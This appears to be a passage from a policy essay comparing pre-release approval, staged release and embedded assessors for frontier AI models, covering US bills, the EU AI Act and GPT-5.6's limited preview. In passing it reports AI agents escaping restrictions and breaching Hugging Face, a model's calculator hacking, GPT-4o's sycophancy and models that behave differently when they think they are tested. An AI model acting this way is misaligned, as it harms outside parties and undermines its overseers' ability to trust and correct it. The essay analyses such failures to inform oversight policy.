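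These tests would give an official evidence of what a model can do to computer systems. That evidence can help prevent irreversible harm, because a developer can add protection before an attacker gets the model. The tests reveal little about whether the model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for release before the scheme was in place. The White House's cyber security office and its science and technology office asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos.

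The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government responded, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI told them that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The public release began on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

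Thirteen days with so few customers could expose frequent failures but not rare ones. If each of the 20 organisations gave the model 10,000 tasks a day, the total would be 2.6 million, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks would have a 23% chance of appearing. As with Project Glasswing, trusted partners' use of a model also reveals little about how the public would use it.

The review could not protect anyone from models that OpenAI was still testing. When the preview began, the company's agents were already taking control of the internal package store that they later used to get into Hugging Face.

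The government also did not publish the conditions that GPT-5.6 had to meet. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that in August senators were still asking the administration which agencies make such decisions and under what legal authority. Without published conditions, outsiders can't tell whether the preview produced any evidence that affected the decision.

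### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must notify the Commission of such a model, test it, reduce the risks they find and keep it secure. After release, they must report serious incidents without undue delay.

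The EU's AI Act doesn't require the European Commission to approve a model before release. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The Commission therefore sees mainly the developer's own evidence, although it can demand access to a model and run its own tests.

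The duty to report incidents lets the Commission learn about failures that appear late or are caused by changed conditions, which a report written at release can't reveal. But the code concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Flattery like that of the GPT-4o update would fall outside the list unless someone classed it as manipulation. A recall order also has little effect on a model whose weights are already public.

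Some US states have similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also count certain deceptions by a model as safety incidents, such as tricking its developer to evade controls or monitoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft of June 2026 left out deception but dropped the state laws' requirement that other incidents cause actual harm. The federal draft would be better at collecting near misses, which may be the only warning before an irreversible failure, and the state laws are better on deception, but a single law could cover both.

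### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, a day after three House members released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

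The MONITOR Act comes closest to aviation's type certificate, because developers would need approval, based on tests by independent organisations, to release an advanced model. These tests are well suited to finding frequent failures, like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but much less likely to find rare or delayed ones. Under this law, an outsider could have stopped Astra even if OpenAI had wanted to release it.

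The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a developer would have to publish a report on the capabilities, intended uses and risks of any new or "substantially modified" model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If regulators read "substantially modified" narrowly, they might have exempted OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company presented as an improvement to an existing model.

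Independent verifiers would also check the largest developers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that an earlier draft would have had them monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year. Continuous monitoring could catch failures that develop slowly or appear only in new uses. Reports every six months would be too slow on their own, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July version included emergency orders that could restrict a model even inside the company.

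The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test each model against government standards before internal use as well as public release, so they could see failures that never reach customers. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which would help staged deployment by keeping successive models similar.

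Even these evaluators might have been too late for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents first escaped their restrictions during training and then attacked during tests. The evaluators would need access to live monitoring of training and testing as well as to the finished model. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

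The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This would help developers stop a failing model, but only if somebody has noticed the failure.

Anthropic has privately offered Congress its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that often lied to users about its work would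 probably not meet these conditions, so the developer would still decide whether to release it.

### The case for approval

Approval is most attractive when the first failure would do irreversible harm. A staged release finds a failure by letting it happen to somebody, which is unacceptable if the failure is a deadly biological attack. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) described the risks as catastrophic and possibly existential. It asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them.

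An approver still needs a way to find a failure, and a very rare one will probably escape its tests just as it escapes the developer's. Testing for dangerous capabilities, which led OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra, partly avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release gate would constrain developers only to the extent that the responsible agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

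Supporters of approval disagree about who should do the testing. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The Washington Examiner article argues for licensed private verifiers, on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. If so, an approval law passed now would initially certify models on weak evidence.

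Another argument is that companies should not judge themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff cites Congress's failure to regulate social media (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, which supports their argument.

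An outside approver can still depend on the company for information. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without seeing the test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. A government approver may also have political motives. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who describes the current system as informal licensing "with no consistent rules". Other critics warn that a government with no published criteria or appeals could favour some companies over others. This is a good objection to how officials handled GPT-5.6, but a much weaker one to a law with public standards and a right of appeal.

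*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, identifies several further ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit for drug-style approval. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the full range of possible harms, the risks can spread from one place to another, and many different companies and users shape what a model does. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can change what an approved model is able to do the next day by connecting it to a payment system. Drug trials also mainly measure effects on the people taking the drug, whereas OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which was not a customer in that test.

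These difficulties don't rule out approval. Carpenter and Ezell object to applying the drug model too simply, and they want regulators to learn from better tests and other forms of AI regulation. The FDA can already approve planned changes to medical software in advance, which deals with part of the problem of a changing product. An AI approver could likewise limit its approval to certain tools and uses and require new evidence before a developer adds more, which would bring approval closer to a staged release.

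### The case for staged release

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Its long-running model is good evidence for this, because it took unauthorised actions that no earlier test had revealed. The company also objects to government control over who gets a model first. It agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", partly because it keeps useful tools from people who need them.

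Supporters of approval can reply that tests need not be limited to a fixed list of behaviours. OpenAI's automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although nobody had listed it as a behaviour to test for. Real use also helps only if someone notices a failure and acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before the Hugging Face breach, and more exposure to real use would not have corrected the company's failure to respond.

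Another advantage of real use is that a model is less likely to mistake it for a test, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. Some people therefore want developers to treat gradual release as a formal part of their safety evidence, as software companies do with beta testing.

However, GPT-5.2 was no better at recognising replayed conversations, which put no user at risk. Models can also mistake real settings for simulations. Claude Mythos 5 often decided that the real people it was attacking were simulated. Staged release has the clearest advantage for behaviour that testers can't yet imitate convincingly, such as sabotage of safety research, but testing for that behaviour on real work could be dangerous.

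A more sceptical view is that staged release adds little if a developer's other safeguards work. If tests before release reliably find dangerous capabilities, and filters and monitoring reliably stop misuse, a small first release will reveal little more. The benefit is smaller still when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last. By contrast, OpenAI had a strong reason to go slowly with GPT-2 in 2019, because it was publishing the model's weights and could not withdraw a version once people had copied it. It released progressively larger versions over nine months.

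The condition in this argument is demanding, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that developers did not meet it. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Anthropic's audit gave no warning of Mythos 5's worst conduct. The argument also concerns misuse by people more than misbehaviour by the model. Good filters may stop a criminal from getting help with a cyberattack but not stop an agent from deleting a customer's files by mistake. Staged release is a valuable check on safeguards that might have failed, provided it lasts long enough and someone is watching for the right problems.

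### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have begun letting outsiders observe their work continuously instead of only testing a finished model. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

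OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Assessors with this access could catch failures that neither a test at release nor a trial on customers would reveal. They might have learned about the message board that OpenAI's leaders did not know about in July, or asked why bad news had not reached decision-makers, as happened at Boeing. They can also follow a model from training through internal use to public release. Because METR works with both companies, it may recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other, as far as confidentiality allows.

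Unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator's legal powers, AI assessors can't stop a company from acting. They can only persuade it or publish their findings. Publication is also limited, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its AI research showed. Each company agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so an assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

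Legislation could correct some of this. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff as evaluators, and the government could act on their findings. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. How much the auditors catch will depend on what they can see and publish, and on whether anyone must act on their warnings.

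### Numerical conditions for widening a release

None of these laws and proposals appears to set a numerical condition for moving a model from a small group of users to a larger one. Their numbers serve other purposes. The executive order limits the government's examination of a model to 30 days, and the EU uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to determine which models face the strictest duties. Anthropic's figures of $1 billion and 50 people concern when the government could block a model.

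Utah's pilot with Legion shows that such a condition is possible, because the state set minimum rates of agreement with physicians in advance. For GPT-5.6, the government published neither a required number of tasks nor a maximum number of failures.

A condition for frontier models would have to specify the failure, the amount of use and the sensitivity of the monitors. To show with 95% confidence that an agent takes a seriously harmful action in no more than one task in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tasks without such an action, by the rule of three. If the monitors detected only 30% of such actions, the developer would need about 10 million tasks without an alarm. The developer would also have to measure the monitors' detection rate, for example by inserting known failures into the records and counting how many the monitors found, and restart the count of tasks after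 any substantial change to the model.
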